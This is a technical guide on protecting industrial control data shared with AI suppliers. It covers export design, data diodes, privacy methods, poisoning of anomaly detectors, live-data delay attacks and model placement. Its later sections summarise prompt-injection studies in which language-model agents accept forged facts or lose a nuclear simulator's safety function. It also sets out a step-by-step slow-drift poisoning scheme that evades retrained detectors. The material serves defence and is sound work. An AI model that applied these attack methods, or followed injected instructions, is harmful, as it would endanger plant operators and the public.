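An hour of flow and level readings is enough to calculate a tank's cross-sectional area. If inflow is 400 cubic metres an hour, demand is 300 and the level rises 0.2 metres an hour, the area is 100 / 0.2 = 500 square metres. The highest flow in the archive approximates the pump's capacity, and the levels at which the pump usually starts and stops show the control band. A model that proposes setpoints has to learn these relationships, so the owner cannot filter them all out of the data.

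Attackers need this kind of knowledge to do anything more precise than switch equipment off. Green, Krotofil and Abbasi coined the term "process comprehension" for it in their 2017 paper *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*. They built a small test installation and examined what each device's configuration revealed. Control logic copied straight from a PLC, without comments or readable names, was extremely hard to interpret, but the engineer's own copy, with titles and descriptions, was much easier. The historian's configuration matched readable names to controller addresses and showed which measurements mattered to managers. No single device gave a complete picture, so an attacker had to collect and match several sources. A well-labelled training archive would give an attacker much of that information already matched.

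In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack commercial PLCs connected to simulated processes. Among runs in which an agent changed a value that the process used, 64.0% reached their physical objective when the agent could observe the process in more detail, compared with 44.2% otherwise. The agents watched a live process, so the result is only indirect evidence about the risk from stolen archives.

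### Thefts from utilities

*VOLTZITE Espionage Operations Targeting U.S. Critical Systems* (Hanrahan, 2024) describes a break-in at an American water and electric utility in early 2023. Hanrahan works for Dragos, which sells security monitoring for plants. The intruders' activity overlaps with that of a group better known as Volt Typhoon. They took details of operational processes, equipment and SCADA configurations, maps of the network and lists of critical customers. The map data came from a server next to the control network. In one of the group's intrusions, segmentation kept the attackers out of the control network, but they still took operational data.

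According to CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), Volt Typhoon collected diagrams and documentation on SCADA systems, relays and switchgear from one victim's file server and probably sent them out of the network. US agencies attribute the group to the Chinese state and believe it mainly gathers information that would help with later physical attacks.

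Exactly what intruders took is harder to establish. A Dragos case study (2025) names one victim, the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments in Massachusetts, whose story closely resembles that of Hanrahan's unnamed utility. It reports that the compromised information included no customer-sensitive data. WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon's Breach* dates the start of the intrusion to February 2023, about ten months before its discovery, and quotes a Dragos expert who says the attackers were after the grid's operating procedures and layout data. But a Littleton speaker quoted in Energy Central's *Dragos details LELWD's fight against VOLTZITE cyberattack, following 300-day OT network breach* doubted that the attackers had compromised anything related to the substation or engineering. The utility may well be right, but an owner who wants more certainty needs access logs from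 before the break-in. ASD's ACSC also suggests canary tokens, decoys that raise an alert when someone touches them.

The thefts have since become more specific. Dragos (2026) reports that one group takes network diagrams, alarm data and process information from engineering workstations. The group behind the 2023 break-in has taken configuration files and alarm data to learn which conditions would trigger a shutdown. This matters to AI projects because alarm logs are an obvious source of labels for fault-prediction models. If a log includes the alarm limits, anyone who reads it can learn how far a process can go before anyone reacts, so the owner should protect those limits as engineering data.

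### How much to send

Suppose the whole waterworks, including its filters and chemical dosing, records 5,000 measurements a second. Each takes 16 bytes, enough for a value, a time stamp and an identifier. The daily volume is:

5,000 × 16 × 86,400 = 6.9 billion bytes, or about 6.9 GB

If 5,000 sensors each report once a second and produce 6.9 GB a day, sending one-minute averages instead cuts the volume by a factor of 60, to about 115 MB a day. Even the full data, sent live, needs only a steady 0.64 megabits a second. Three years of full past records come to 7.6 terabytes and take a week to send at 100 megabits a second, while three years of averages take less than three hours.

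Averaging can hide brief events that matter for training. When a pump stops suddenly, a pressure wave may pass through the pipe in a few seconds. If the pressure doubles from 5 to 10 bar for three seconds, the average for that minute rises only to 5.25 bar, which looks like ordinary variation. The event would be lost from the training data for a model that predicts pipe damage. The plant could send the minimum and maximum with each average, which would triple the data volume, or send full-resolution data only for the minutes around each pump start and stop.

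The setpoint model can learn from tank level, pump flow, town demand and pump state, so it doesn't need data from all 5,000 sensors. It doesn't need the fast events either, so one-minute averages are enough, and three years of them take up about 100 MB. Sending only these four measurements cuts the volume by a factor of 1,250, far more than averaging does, and keeps the dosing and filter data on site. Suppliers often prefer to receive everything in case something proves useful. The owner should ask them to justify each measurement, since it is easier to add one later than to withdraw one already sent.

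### One record's route to the supplier

In an example transfer, a flow meter measures 400 cubic metres an hour at 06:30:07, and the reading passes through the one-way gateway between the control zone and the historian.

1. An export program selects the reading because pump flow is on a list of approved measurements. Everything else stays in the historian, including measurements that engineers add later.
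2. The program filters the data. It merges the reading into the average for 06:30, replaces the sensor's name with a neutral code, and divides the flow by the pump's maximum of 800, so 400 becomes 0.5. Controller addresses, alarm limits and operators' notes stay behind. Scaling hides the size of the pump, but a reader can still work out how many hours it takes to fill the tank.
3. The program collects the day's averages in a file, signs it and encrypts it so that only the supplier can open it. It then copies the file to a server in the DMZ. This copy can pass through a second one-way gateway. An intruder on the DMZ server would find only files that the server itself cannot decrypt.
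4. The DMZ server opens a connection to the supplier and uploads the file. The firewall refuses every connection that starts outside. If the line fails, the file waits in the DMZ, and the server deletes it once the supplier confirms receipt.
5. The supplier stores the file apart from other customers' data and logs who opens it. It has to decrypt the records to train on them, so from this point their secrecy depends on the supplier's own security.
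6. On an agreed date the supplier deletes the records. Backups make this difficult, but if the supplier has encrypted each customer's storage with a separate key, destroying every copy of that key makes all the stored copies unreadable at once.

The export route protects only the copies sent through it, so a careful export serves little purpose if a consultant already has the full archive on a laptop. ASD's ACSC asks owners whether vendors, consultants or insurers hold plant data, whether engineers keep files in email or on laptops, and whether antivirus software sends copies of suspicious files to its maker.

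### How a one-way gateway works

A typical one-way gateway has a light source on the plant side and a light detector on the receiving side, joined by one optical fibre. The receiving side has no light source to send data back, so a stolen password or a software fault there cannot create a return path.

Most network protocols need a return path, however. TCP, the protocol behind most file transfers, waits for the receiver to acknowledge what has arrived. Encrypted web connections begin with both ends exchanging messages to agree on keys. Neither works across the one-way fibre. The gateway therefore has a computer on each side that acts as the other end of the connection. The one on the plant side requests data, receives the answer, and transmits the content without waiting for a reply. The one on the far side reassembles the content and answers requests from outside the plant. It can supply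 only data that have already arrived, so nobody outside can use it to query the plant. The data must be encrypted before they cross the fibre, as the file is in step 3.

Without acknowledgements, the sender cannot detect missing data. Suppose the plant sends its 6.9 GB a day in packets of 1,000 bytes and one packet in 10,000 is lost. It then loses about 690 of its 6.9 million packets each day. If the gateway sends every packet twice and the losses are independent, both copies are lost for one packet in 100 million, or about once every two weeks. Real losses tend to cluster, for example while the receiving computer restarts, so the gateway should send the second copy minutes or hours after the first.

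Sequence numbers let the receiver detect any gaps that remain. Someone then has to phone plant staff and ask them to resend the data, or the plant can resend the past week's records on a schedule. A training set can usually tolerate a few missing minutes as long as the receiver marks them as missing. Filling a gap with the last known value is worse, because the model will then learn that the flow sometimes stays exactly constant.

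An outward gateway protects the plant but does not keep its data secret. An intruder who reaches the sending side can use it to send out anything the gateway software accepts. The gateway transmits false readings as well as true ones. It also does not block other ways in, such as a technician's memory stick or the cellular gateways through which, according to Dragos, attackers reached American pipeline operations. It would not have prevented the theft of map data that Hanrahan describes, because the server was outside the control network.

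Buyers should also check what a product called a data diode contains. *Implementation of the NOA concept in process technology*, an article by the industrial electronics maker Phoenix Contact, explains the NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA), in which a side channel reads data from every level of a plant without altering the existing control system. The article calls the diode in this scheme "figurative" and advises plants to start with security routers and add purpose-built diodes later. A router is a reasonable start, but its protection, like a firewall's, depends on its settings.

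### Pushing data out or letting the supplier in

Instead of exporting data, a plant can give the supplier a remote login and let its staff fetch what they need. Suppliers like this arrangement because an engineer who finds something odd in the training data can check the historian directly and settle the question in minutes.

A remote login needs an inbound network path and an account, and both exist whether or not the supplier is using them. The supplier's engineer can read everything the account permits, and so can anyone who steals the password. Volt Typhoon relies heavily on valid accounts, which makes its activity hard to distinguish from ordinary work. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (2026), a British-led publication from ASD's ACSC, lists remote access, third-party support and data sharing among the reasons plants are becoming more exposed.

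In a push arrangement, the plant starts every transfer and decides what goes into it. Both ASD's ACSC and CISA recommend this, and CISA wants AI systems to get their data without persistent access to the plant's network. However, the plant's staff have to maintain the export and answer the supplier's questions, which a small utility may find burdensome. If a problem requires the supplier to log in, the plant can open a supervised session through the DMZ for an afternoon and close the account afterwards.

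### Training on the premises

The owner could avoid the transfer by having the vendor bring its training software to the plant. CISA and its partners tell owners to ask vendors whether they can work on-site or without a continuous connection to their cloud.

On-site training is realistic for the waterworks. An ordinary server can train a forecaster on 100 MB of data, and the accuracy should match that of off-site training on the same records. However, the owner has to run the training zone itself and needs someone who can tell a good training run from a bad one. The supplier may refuse to let its software leave its premises. On-site training also prevents the supplier from combining records from several customers, which could matter for rare events such as a burst main. If the supplier's method doesn't depend on other plants' data, on-site training is probably the best option for a model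 this small.

### Federated learning

Federated learning lets several sites train one model without pooling their records. A coordinator sends the current weights to every site. Each site trains on its own data for a while and returns its new weights, and the coordinator averages them:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

Here *w₁* is the set of weights from the first site and *n₁* is the number of records it used. The coordinator sends out the average and the cycle repeats, often for a hundred rounds or more.

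Even if sites keep their records and send only model updates, the updates can reveal the records. Take a simple model that predicts demand as *ŷ* = *w·x* + *b*, where *x* is a list of readings. If a site trains on a single record with true demand *y*, using squared error, the correction to *w* is proportional to (*ŷ* − *y*)*x* and the correction to *b* is proportional to (*ŷ* − *y*). Dividing the first by the second gives *x*, the exact readings. Real updates combine many records and training steps, which makes recovering the readings much harder but not impossible. Secure aggregation adds protection by hiding each site's update from the coordinator. Each pair of sites agrees on a random number that one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the random numbers cancel when the coordinator sums the updates.

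In a control network, the traffic pattern is a bigger obstacle. Off-site training requires delivering a model into the network a few times a year, but federated learning requires a delivery every round. It therefore does not work behind a one-way gateway that only lets data out, and each delivery is a chance to tamper with the model. Federated learning also uses more bandwidth here. A model with a million 4-byte weights requires 4 MB of traffic each way per round, or 400 MB each way over 100 rounds, while the waterworks' selected records for three years total 100 MB.

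The accuracy of a federated model depends on how similar the sites are. An average of models from a seaside resort and an industrial town may not forecast demand well for either. Each site may then have to retrain the shared model on its own data. Federated learning makes the most sense for a company with many similar pumping stations, each with too few records to train a good model alone.

### Differential privacy and learned encodings

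Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. During training, the software caps each record's influence on the weights and adds random noise. Formally, a training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn from the model about whether a particular record was in the data. Apart from the small allowance δ, including the record changes the probability of any result by at most about 11% at ε = 0.1 and by at most a factor of about 2.7 at ε = 1.

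Differential privacy can hide the habits of a waterworks' customers, provided that one "record" means a household's entire history. It is poorly suited to hiding details of the plant's equipment. The tank's surface area, for example, affects every record in the archive, so removing one record does nothing to hide it. Widening the protection from one minute of data to an hour also multiplies ε by 60.

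With a learned encoding, the plant trains a network called an encoder, which turns each record into a few numbers, and sends only those numbers to the supplier. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (Samuelson, 2026) compared this approach with differential privacy on a standard set of handwritten digits. The encoders reduced each 784-pixel image to two numbers. In every case, a simple classifier then had to identify the digit.

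| What the classifier learned from | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raw images | 92.42% |
| Raw images, with differential privacy | 91.78% |
| Encodings from an encoder trained without the right answers | 19.69% |
| Encodings from an encoder trained with the right answers | 98.61% |

Differential privacy reduced performance by only 0.64 percentage points, but at ε = 7.992, which allows the probability of a given output to change by a factor of almost 3,000. That factor is an upper limit, and real attacks may achieve far less. A strong guarantee would probably reduce performance more.

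The accuracy gain in the last row probably comes from the encoder's deep network rather than the encoding. That network had already learned to separate the digits, whereas the raw images went straight to a simple classifier. Deep networks trained on the raw images routinely exceed 99%. A plant that could train an equally good encoder for water demand would already have done most of the supplier's work.

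Samuelson, an executive at Integrated Quantum Technologies, also argues mathematically that nobody can reverse the encodings. Many different inputs share an encoding, so an attacker can't recover the exact input. But an attacker seldom needs an exact record, and an encoding that lets the supplier forecast demand has to preserve information about demand.

Homomorphic encryption would hide more, because the supplier could compute on the encrypted data without decrypting it. Samuelson cites an earlier system that classified the same digits this way. Encryption expanded one 784-byte image to 367.5 megabytes, or to 91.9 kilobytes per image when the system packed 4,096 images together, which is still more than 100 times the original size. These figures are for running a finished model rather than training one.

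Results on handwritten digits are poor evidence of how a method will perform on years of pump data, so an owner should ask for a test on the plant's own records. The supplier can train one model on ordinary data and another on protected data, then compare their errors on a year of data used to train neither. To test for leakage, the plant can add a few invented days to the training data and hold back similar ones. If the model predicts the added days noticeably better than the ones held back, it has memorized some of its training data, and whoever holds the model may be able to detect or extract that data.

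### Synthetic data

The plant can train a generator on its archive and send the supplier only synthetic data, which are artificial records that resemble the real ones. A generator that fits the archive too closely may reproduce real days almost unchanged, so its output needs the same leakage test as a model. Generators also tend to miss rare events such as a burst main, which leaves the model untrained for them. CISA and its partners list dependence on synthetic data among the risks that owners should protect their datasets against.

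The other source is a simulator, which an engineer could use with the tank equation and a range of invented demand curves to produce years of plausible levels and flows in an afternoon, including overflows that the real plant has never had. These records contain no real customer's behaviour, but they contain the tank's dimensions unless the engineer changes them. They work best as an addition to real data, because a model trained only on a simulation also learns the simulation's simplifications.

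### Contract terms

Once the supplier has decrypted the records, the owner depends mostly on the contract. CISA recommends a data usage policy that covers where data reside, which paths they take, and how the supplier encrypts and stores them. The waterworks could ask for terms like these:

| Subject | Requirement | How the owner can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | The supplier trains only this plant's model, and asks before using the records for anything else | Training log for each model version |
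| Location | Records, backups and remote staff stay in named countries | Access logs and a yearly audit |
| Subcontractors | The supplier names every company that can reach the records, including its cloud company | List with each renewal |
| Government demands | The supplier reports any demand for the records, where the law allows it | No reliable check |
| Deletion | The supplier destroys records and keys within 30 days of the end of training | Signed statement and key-management log |

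Data reuse is the contract term most likely to cause an argument. A supplier with records from fifty waterworks can build a better product than one with records from a single customer, and the customers benefit too. An owner could reasonably agree to have its data pooled in return for a lower price, as long as it knows that it is selling the use of that data.

CISA and its partners warn that a foreign company may have to follow its own government's orders even when they conflict with a customer's interests. Keeping plant data in a local data centre offers limited protection if the operator is subject to such orders. Encryption doesn't solve this, because the supplier needs the key to train the model.

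Contracts for ordinary equipment need the same attention. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may require an internet connection. A new pump drive could bypass the export program and send operating data to its manufacturer, so the purchase contract should let the operator turn off its AI features.

### Deleting data from a trained model

After the training files are deleted, the model still retains what it learned from them. Three years of one-minute averages for four measurements come to 6.3 million values. A forecaster with 10,000 weights cannot store them all, but it can retain the usual shape of a day and perhaps a few unusual days, and a larger model could retain more.

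For a few simple methods, the supplier can remove a record exactly. Linear regression depends only on certain sums over the data, so the supplier can subtract the record's contribution from those sums and recalculate the weights. This doesn't work for a neural network, because each training step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced. One record therefore influences every later step, and its effect isn't confined to particular weights.

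The reliable way to remove a record from a trained model is to retrain from scratch without it. A supplier can reduce that work by splitting the data into, say, twelve parts, training a small model on each, and combining their forecasts. Deleting a record then means retraining just one small model, but each model is trained on only a twelfth of the data and may be less accurate. Quicker methods adjust the finished weights to cancel a record's influence, but their success is hard to prove, because a model that no longer reproduces a record under one test may still reveal it under another.

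Retraining the waterworks' own small model from scratch is affordable. But if the supplier has pooled the records into a model that fifty customers use, removing one customer's data would mean retraining and retesting the model, then redelivering it to the other forty-nine. Before the first transfer, an owner who wants a right to deletion should therefore prohibit pooling and require the supplier to destroy its copies of the plant's model when the contract ends.

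## False data reaching the model, in training and in operation

If the level gauge at the waterworks reports two metres when the tank holds three, the model server receives a correctly formatted number from an authorized machine, and the model proposes inflow that the tank doesn't need. This can happen with every conduit working as designed, because conduit rules can check who sent a message, whether its format is right and whether anyone changed it on the way, but not whether the reading matches the water level.

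A worn-out gauge can feed a model false data as easily as an attacker can. False live readings distort the model's outputs only while they last, but false training records can keep the outputs wrong even after someone repairs the gauge. Language models may also mistake a sentence in a log or manual for an instruction.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. Most industrial experiments on data poisoning involve anomaly detectors, models that learn a plant's normal behaviour and raise an alarm when readings depart from it. Researchers often use records from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a scaled-down treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The records cover seven days of normal operation and four days with a total of 36 attacks.

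*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studies a detector that a plant periodically retrains on its own recent readings. The attacker controls a sensor but cannot enter the plant's network, so the PLC and the detector receive the same false value. The attacker also knows the detector's weights and retraining schedule. Even so, the detector resisted poisoning for all ten SWaT attacks that Kravchik and Shabtai tried to hide.

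Ten months later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested poisoning on seven SWaT attacks that falsify a tank's level. Poisoning hid all seven from a detector that examined two consecutive readings at a time. When the detector examined 30, the simpler of their two poisoning methods still hid six attacks, and the more elaborate one hid four.

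They also tested three defences. A lower alarm threshold forced the attacker to inject more false data and blocked some attacks entirely. Longer sequences also helped but slightly reduced the detector's F1 score, from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The third defence was to run two detectors with different sequence lengths. On artificial data, hiding a large manipulation took 62 poisoned samples against the pair, compared with 8 and 5 against the two detectors individually.

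The team simulated its attacks by altering normal records, and calculating the poisoned samples took too long for an attack on a live plant. The reversal within a year also suggests that such results depend heavily on the set-up, so neither paper gives a good estimate of the risk at a particular plant.

An attacker who can reach the archive can feed a model false training data without controlling a sensor. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, mixed SWaT attack records into the supposedly normal data used to train eleven detectors. Adding attack records equal to 1% of the normal records cut the F1 score of the best detector, a recurrent neural network, from 0.881 to 0.440. A detector that measures how far a reading lies from similar past readings fell from 0.848 to 0.335, probably because its stored readings now included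 close matches for the attacks. Principal component analysis (PCA), which summarizes normal behaviour in a few combinations of sensors, started lower, at 0.813, but never lost more than 0.045.

An owner who picks a detector by its score on clean data could therefore pick one of the most fragile. But PCA is not safe against every attacker. Ozbek and colleagues inserted existing attack records, and they cite earlier research in which poisoning distorted PCA detectors.

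### How a slow falsification becomes normal

Both 2020 papers assume that the plant retrains only on readings that raised no alarm. This restriction mainly slows the attacker rather than stopping the attack.

Suppose a detector raises an alarm when the tank level reading differs from its prediction by more than 5 centimetres, and the plant retrains it every week. In the first week, an attacker shifts the reading by 4 centimetres, which raises no alarm, and the retrained detector then predicts the shifted level. In the second week, the attacker can shift the reading by 8 centimetres because that is only 4 from the new prediction. At this rate, the gauge is wrong by a metre after 25 weeks without any alarm having sounded.

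Mixing old data with new slows this down. In a simplified model, let *xₙ* be the false shift in week *n*, *bₙ* the shift the detector has come to expect, and α the weight of the new data:

bₙ₊₁ = bₙ + α(xₙ − bₙ)

The attacker can keep *xₙ* − *bₙ* just under 5 centimetres, so the expected shift can grow without limit, by almost 5α centimetres a week. At α = 0.2, that is about 1 centimetre a week, or a metre in about two years.

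A detector that was never retrained would have raised an alarm in the second week. But it would raise more and more false alarms as the plant changed, which is why owners retrain detectors. Owners could run the original detector alongside the current one and inspect the gauge when their predictions diverge.

The waterworks' forecasting model has the same weakness. If the meter on the main to the town over-reads by slightly more each month, the records look like those of a growing town. Retraining is supposed to adjust the model to real growth, but the meter's readings alone cannot show whether the growth is real.

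### Manipulated live readings

Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (January 2026) showed in *Baiting AI* that an attacker can deceive AI detectors without changing any readings. They built a three-tank plant for mixing liquids, with a Siemens PLC and commercial network equipment. The attacker sits between the PLC and its sensors and valves, and briefly delays genuine messages. The valves then act on outdated information, which spoils the mixture and wears out the equipment.

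In a simulation, two attack programs learned by trial and error which messages to delay and when. They were then tested on the physical plant. Five neural-network detectors monitored for attacks. The table gives the results for the programs' cautious strategy, with random delays for comparison.

| Attack | Share of attack activity detected |
|---|---|
| Random delays | 84–99% |
| Chosen delays, no knowledge of the detector | 69–70% |
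| Chosen delays, partial knowledge | 28–37% |
| Chosen delays, full knowledge | 0.1% or less |

Even the second row overstates the detectors' performance, because only about half of their alarms were correct. The physical effect was modest, with an average error in the controlled values of 3% under the cautious strategy and 9% under a more aggressive one.

Training the detectors on examples of the attack raised detection to only 5–8% when the attacker had full knowledge. The best combination of defences detected 52% of attack activity, averaged across attackers, compared with 33% for three detectors working together without the extra measures. Pasikhani and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, fixed limits in the PLC on how late equipment may respond and how fast a value may change. These limits would be among the cheapest measures to install.

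Delays this short would hardly affect a model that proposes a setpoint every fifteen minutes, but longer delays would. The model server should therefore use a time stamp applied where the measurement was made to reject any reading more than a few minutes old.

### Text that a language model takes as instructions

The waterworks' forecaster takes only numbers as input, so nobody can give it instructions in a log entry. But if the plant also uses a language model to turn maintenance notes into work orders, anyone who can write a note may be able to influence the orders. *NetInjectBench* (2026) calls this indirect prompt injection, in which the malicious instruction is in outside content such as tickets, logs or manuals.

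*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested five language models on six industrial document tasks, including work orders based on sensor logs and technicians' notes. The attacker could only add text, either to a source document or to the end of the prompt. Overall, 65.1% of 3,000 attempts succeeded, and text hidden in a document worked 57.0% of the time. The overall rate probably overstates the risk with current models, since three of the five were small open models and a fourth was the ageing GPT-4o.

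A Claude Sonnet model, the most robust of the five, never followed a command to override its instructions, but it accepted falsified facts in 45% of trials. GPT-4o accepted them in every trial. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which studies language models that read security logs, also reports that production-class models now largely resist direct injections. A false fact presented as a routine correction is harder to reject because people make real corrections in the same way.

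Watson and colleagues recommend checking facts against several sources. The device-configuration tool described in *RAG-Based Auto-Configuration for Industrial Fieldbus Devices* (2026) also applies fixed rules that reject any unsafe value the language model produces. The main remaining risk is a wrong value within the permitted range, such as a temperature limit from a forged pump manual that is ten degrees too high. The paper proposes signing documents and verifying the origin of each passage.

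False data is more dangerous when language models operate equipment. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) put teams of five language-model agents in charge of a simulated nuclear plant. The attacker could only send messages, such as forged regulatory notices, vendor advisories and drafts of revised procedures. When the researchers replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against four models, the plant lost a critical safety function in 8.7% to 12.1% of the sessions. In a larger test with new attacks for each model, the rates for two of the models were 23.7% and 37.5%.

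In that larger test, adding ten layers of guardrails lowered the failure rate by 6.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini and raised it by 2.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. The increase is small enough to be chance, but an owner should still test guardrails with the model that the plant will use. None of the 149 recorded sessions defeated all four models, so requiring all four to agree would have blocked every one. An attacker who knew this could still look for messages that deceive them all. The simulator represents the plant in simplified text, so these rates are not estimates for a real reactor.

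### Signing readings close to the sensor

The first defence for numerical data is a digital signature. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) describes a design in which a device on the plant network collects readings in batches and signs them with a key held in secure hardware. Any later change to a batch invalidates its signature.

Data can still be falsified between the sensor and the device that signs it, because older protocols such as Modbus have no authentication. Putting the signing key in the sensor closes that gap. Some chips can derive a key from tiny variations in their own manufacture, so there is no stored key to copy.

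However, Malikussaid and Sutiyo point out that a compromised sensor can put a valid signature on a false reading. A working sensor with a blocked pressure tube will do the same. Signatures work best against changes in transit and the resending of old readings, as long as each signature also covers the time of measurement and a sequence number. At the waterworks, the level gauge is probably too old to sign anything, so signing would start at the data collector and leave the cable between the two unprotected.

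### A mass balance for the tank

Physics offers a check that doesn't depend on trusting any one instrument. The tank's inflow, outflow and level must agree, so a program can compare the measured change in level with the change that the flows imply:

r = (h₂ − h₁) − (inflow − demand) × Δt / A

With an inflow of 400 cubic metres an hour, a demand of 300 cubic metres an hour and a surface area of 500 square metres, the level should rise 20 centimetres in an hour. If the gauge shows a rise of 5 centimetres, then *r* is −15 centimetres and at least one instrument is wrong.

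Small measurement errors keep *r* from being exactly zero. If each flow meter can be off by 1%, together they can add an error of 7 cubic metres in that hour, or 1.4 centimetres of level. An error of up to 1 centimetre in each gauge reading can add 2 more. A tolerance of 4 centimetres therefore avoids false alarms. Over a whole day with both flows averaging 300, the meter errors can add up to 6 × 24 / 500 = 0.29 metres. With the 2 centimetres of gauge error, a daily check needs a tolerance of about 31 centimetres.

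| Falsification | *r* after one hour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge suddenly reads 50 cm low | −50 cm | Caught |
| The gauge freezes while the level rises 20 cm | −20 cm | Caught |
| The gauge reads a further 3 cm low every hour | −3 cm | Missed by the hourly check, caught by the daily one at −72 cm |
| The gauge reads a further 1 cm low every hour | −1 cm | Missed by both, at −24 cm a day |
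| The inflow meter shows 300 when 400 is flowing, and the gauge stays still | 0 | Missed |
| Both flow meters read 100 too high | 0 | Missed |
| All three instruments repeat yesterday's readings | About 0 | Missed |

The gauge whose reading drifts down by 1 centimetre an hour is dangerous despite its small error. If the controls hold the reported level steady, the real level rises 24 centimetres a day and uses up two metres of spare height in just over eight days. Only the independent high-level switch then prevents an overflow. The two flow meters that read too high pose no immediate danger to the tank, but a model trained on their records would overestimate the town's water use by a third.

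The check requires a separate meter on the outlet. A plant without one may calculate demand from the inflow and the change in level, so *r* is always zero, whatever the instrument readings are.

The water balance takes its tank area from the construction drawings, so retraining cannot change it as it can a trained detector. In one of the SWaT attacks, the reported level rises by a millimetre every second. The waterworks tank would need a net inflow of 1,800 cubic metres an hour to fill that fast, but its pump delivers at most 800.

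When the check fails, the model server should stop using the readings and leave the pump to fallback control. Staff should also mark the readings from that period in the archive so that they don't enter the next training set unnoticed.

### Sensors without a common weakness

A second level gauge would expose the slow slip that the balance misses. But Kravchik and colleagues argue that duplicate sensors protect against faults and not against a targeted attack, because they usually share a location, a level of protection and a supplier, which lets an attacker who can reach one reach the other.

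The second gauge should therefore differ from the first in as many ways as possible. If the first measures pressure at the bottom of the tank, the second could measure the distance to the surface with ultrasound, using its own cable and another manufacturer's electronics. If two gauges disagree, operators know that something is wrong but not which gauge to believe. With three, the plant can use the middle value, so readings of 2.00, 3.00 and 3.02 metres give 3.00. An attacker who controls two of the three can still choose the result.

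Some independent evidence is inexpensive. The pump's power consumption gives a rough estimate of its flow, which would expose an inflow meter that shows 300 when the actual flow is 400. An employee can also check the level once a week with a measuring tape, which a network attack cannot alter.

### Freezing the training data

If records can change after training, nobody can establish later which data a model learned from. The export program in the waterworks already produces one signed file a day. Before each training run, the owner can list the files used and calculate a cryptographic hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The supplier then records the list's version number with the model.

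If staff discover in June that the level gauge has read low since March, they can find every model version trained on data from those months and ask the supplier to retrain from the last list unaffected by the error. The supplier must delete its copy of the records after training to protect confidentiality, so the plant must keep the frozen files itself. It should store them where even the historian's administrators cannot overwrite them.

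Freezing a dataset protects it only from later changes, so any false readings already in it remain. Ozbek and colleagues conclude that offline training data need integrity controls, but they did not test any. The case for versioning therefore rests on its considerable usefulness in an investigation, not on measured resistance to poisoning.

### Holding back a trusted period

The plant can also set aside some weeks of data that it never uses for training, ideally weeks just after staff calibrated the instruments and compared them with manual readings. If a retrained model does much worse on those weeks than the previous model did, either the new data are corrupt or conditions in the town have changed.

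Ozbek and colleagues used clean held-out data in this way. Setting each detector's alarm threshold on clean data did not restore the fragile detectors' performance, but testing on clean data showed how much they had lost. Operators of a real plant may find it harder to be sure that their held-out data are clean.

Their test data also contained attacks. This matters because the poisoning method of Kravchik and colleagues had to keep the detector from raising alarms on normal data, so the poisoned detector would have passed a test on normal weeks alone. The waterworks should add known faults to its trusted set, such as a level reading that falls while inflow exceeds demand. It can later reuse the same data in the acceptance test of the finished model.

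### Approving each retraining

Someone at the plant should approve the data before the supplier retrains the model. The reviewer needs to compare it with both the previous dataset and the oldest trusted one. Comparing it only with the previous one would miss the 4-centimetre steps, because each looks harmless by itself.

For every sizeable shift, the reviewer looks for a physical cause. If average demand has risen 8%, the town may have new houses, a main may be leaking or the outlet meter may be wrong. Customers' bills and building permits, which don't come from the control network, can help identify the cause. Until the reviewer finds it, the plant can keep using the old model or fallback control.

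A review like this might take a day, which is manageable a few times a year. With weekly retraining it would soon become a formality, so a plant that cannot review every dataset properly should retrain less often.

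## Where the model runs

The waterworks could run its finished model inside the PLC, on a device beside the PLC, on a server at the site, or in the supplier's cloud. A model farther from the pump can be larger and draw on more data, but more equipment and more people come between its output and the pump.

### The timing condition

A control system repeats its work at a fixed interval, the control period *T*. An answer has to take effect within that period:

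t(sensing) + t(network) + t(inference) + t(checking) + t(actuation) ≤ T

The network term includes the delay in both directions. Each term should be the longest delay the plant expects, because a loop that is fast on average can still miss its deadline. *Sugar Shack 4.0* (2025) cites an experiment in which a motor-control loop with a 300-millisecond cycle took 189.6 milliseconds on average, but its slowest round trip took 354.5 milliseconds.

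The reported jitter, or variation in delay, was 32 milliseconds. If that is a standard deviation and the delays followed a bell curve, a trip that slow would happen about once a month in continuous operation. Extreme network delays are usually more common than a bell curve implies, so engineers have to measure them rather than infer them from the average.

Rare delays matter more when the loop's period is short. If one answer in a million is late, a loop with a 5-millisecond period has 17 late answers a day. The waterworks' model, which proposes a setpoint every 15 minutes, would have one every 28 years.

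The table compares the waterworks tank with a hypothetical motor drive that positions bottles on a conveyor every 5 milliseconds. The figures are illustrative, except those for inference in the PLC, which are derived from measurements described below.

| Step | Drive, model in the PLC, worst case | Drive, model on a site server, average | Drive, model on a site server, worst case | Tank, model in the cloud, worst case |
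|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 0.5 ms | 0.5 ms | 0.5 ms | 60 s |
| Network, both ways | 0 | 2 ms | 20 ms | 30 s |
| Inference | 2.2 ms | 0.1 ms | 0.5 ms | 5 s |
| Checking | 0.1 ms | 0.1 ms | 0.1 ms | 1 s |
| Actuation | 0.5 ms | 0.5 ms | 0.5 ms | 30 s |
| Total | 3.3 ms | 3.2 ms | 21.6 ms | 126 s |
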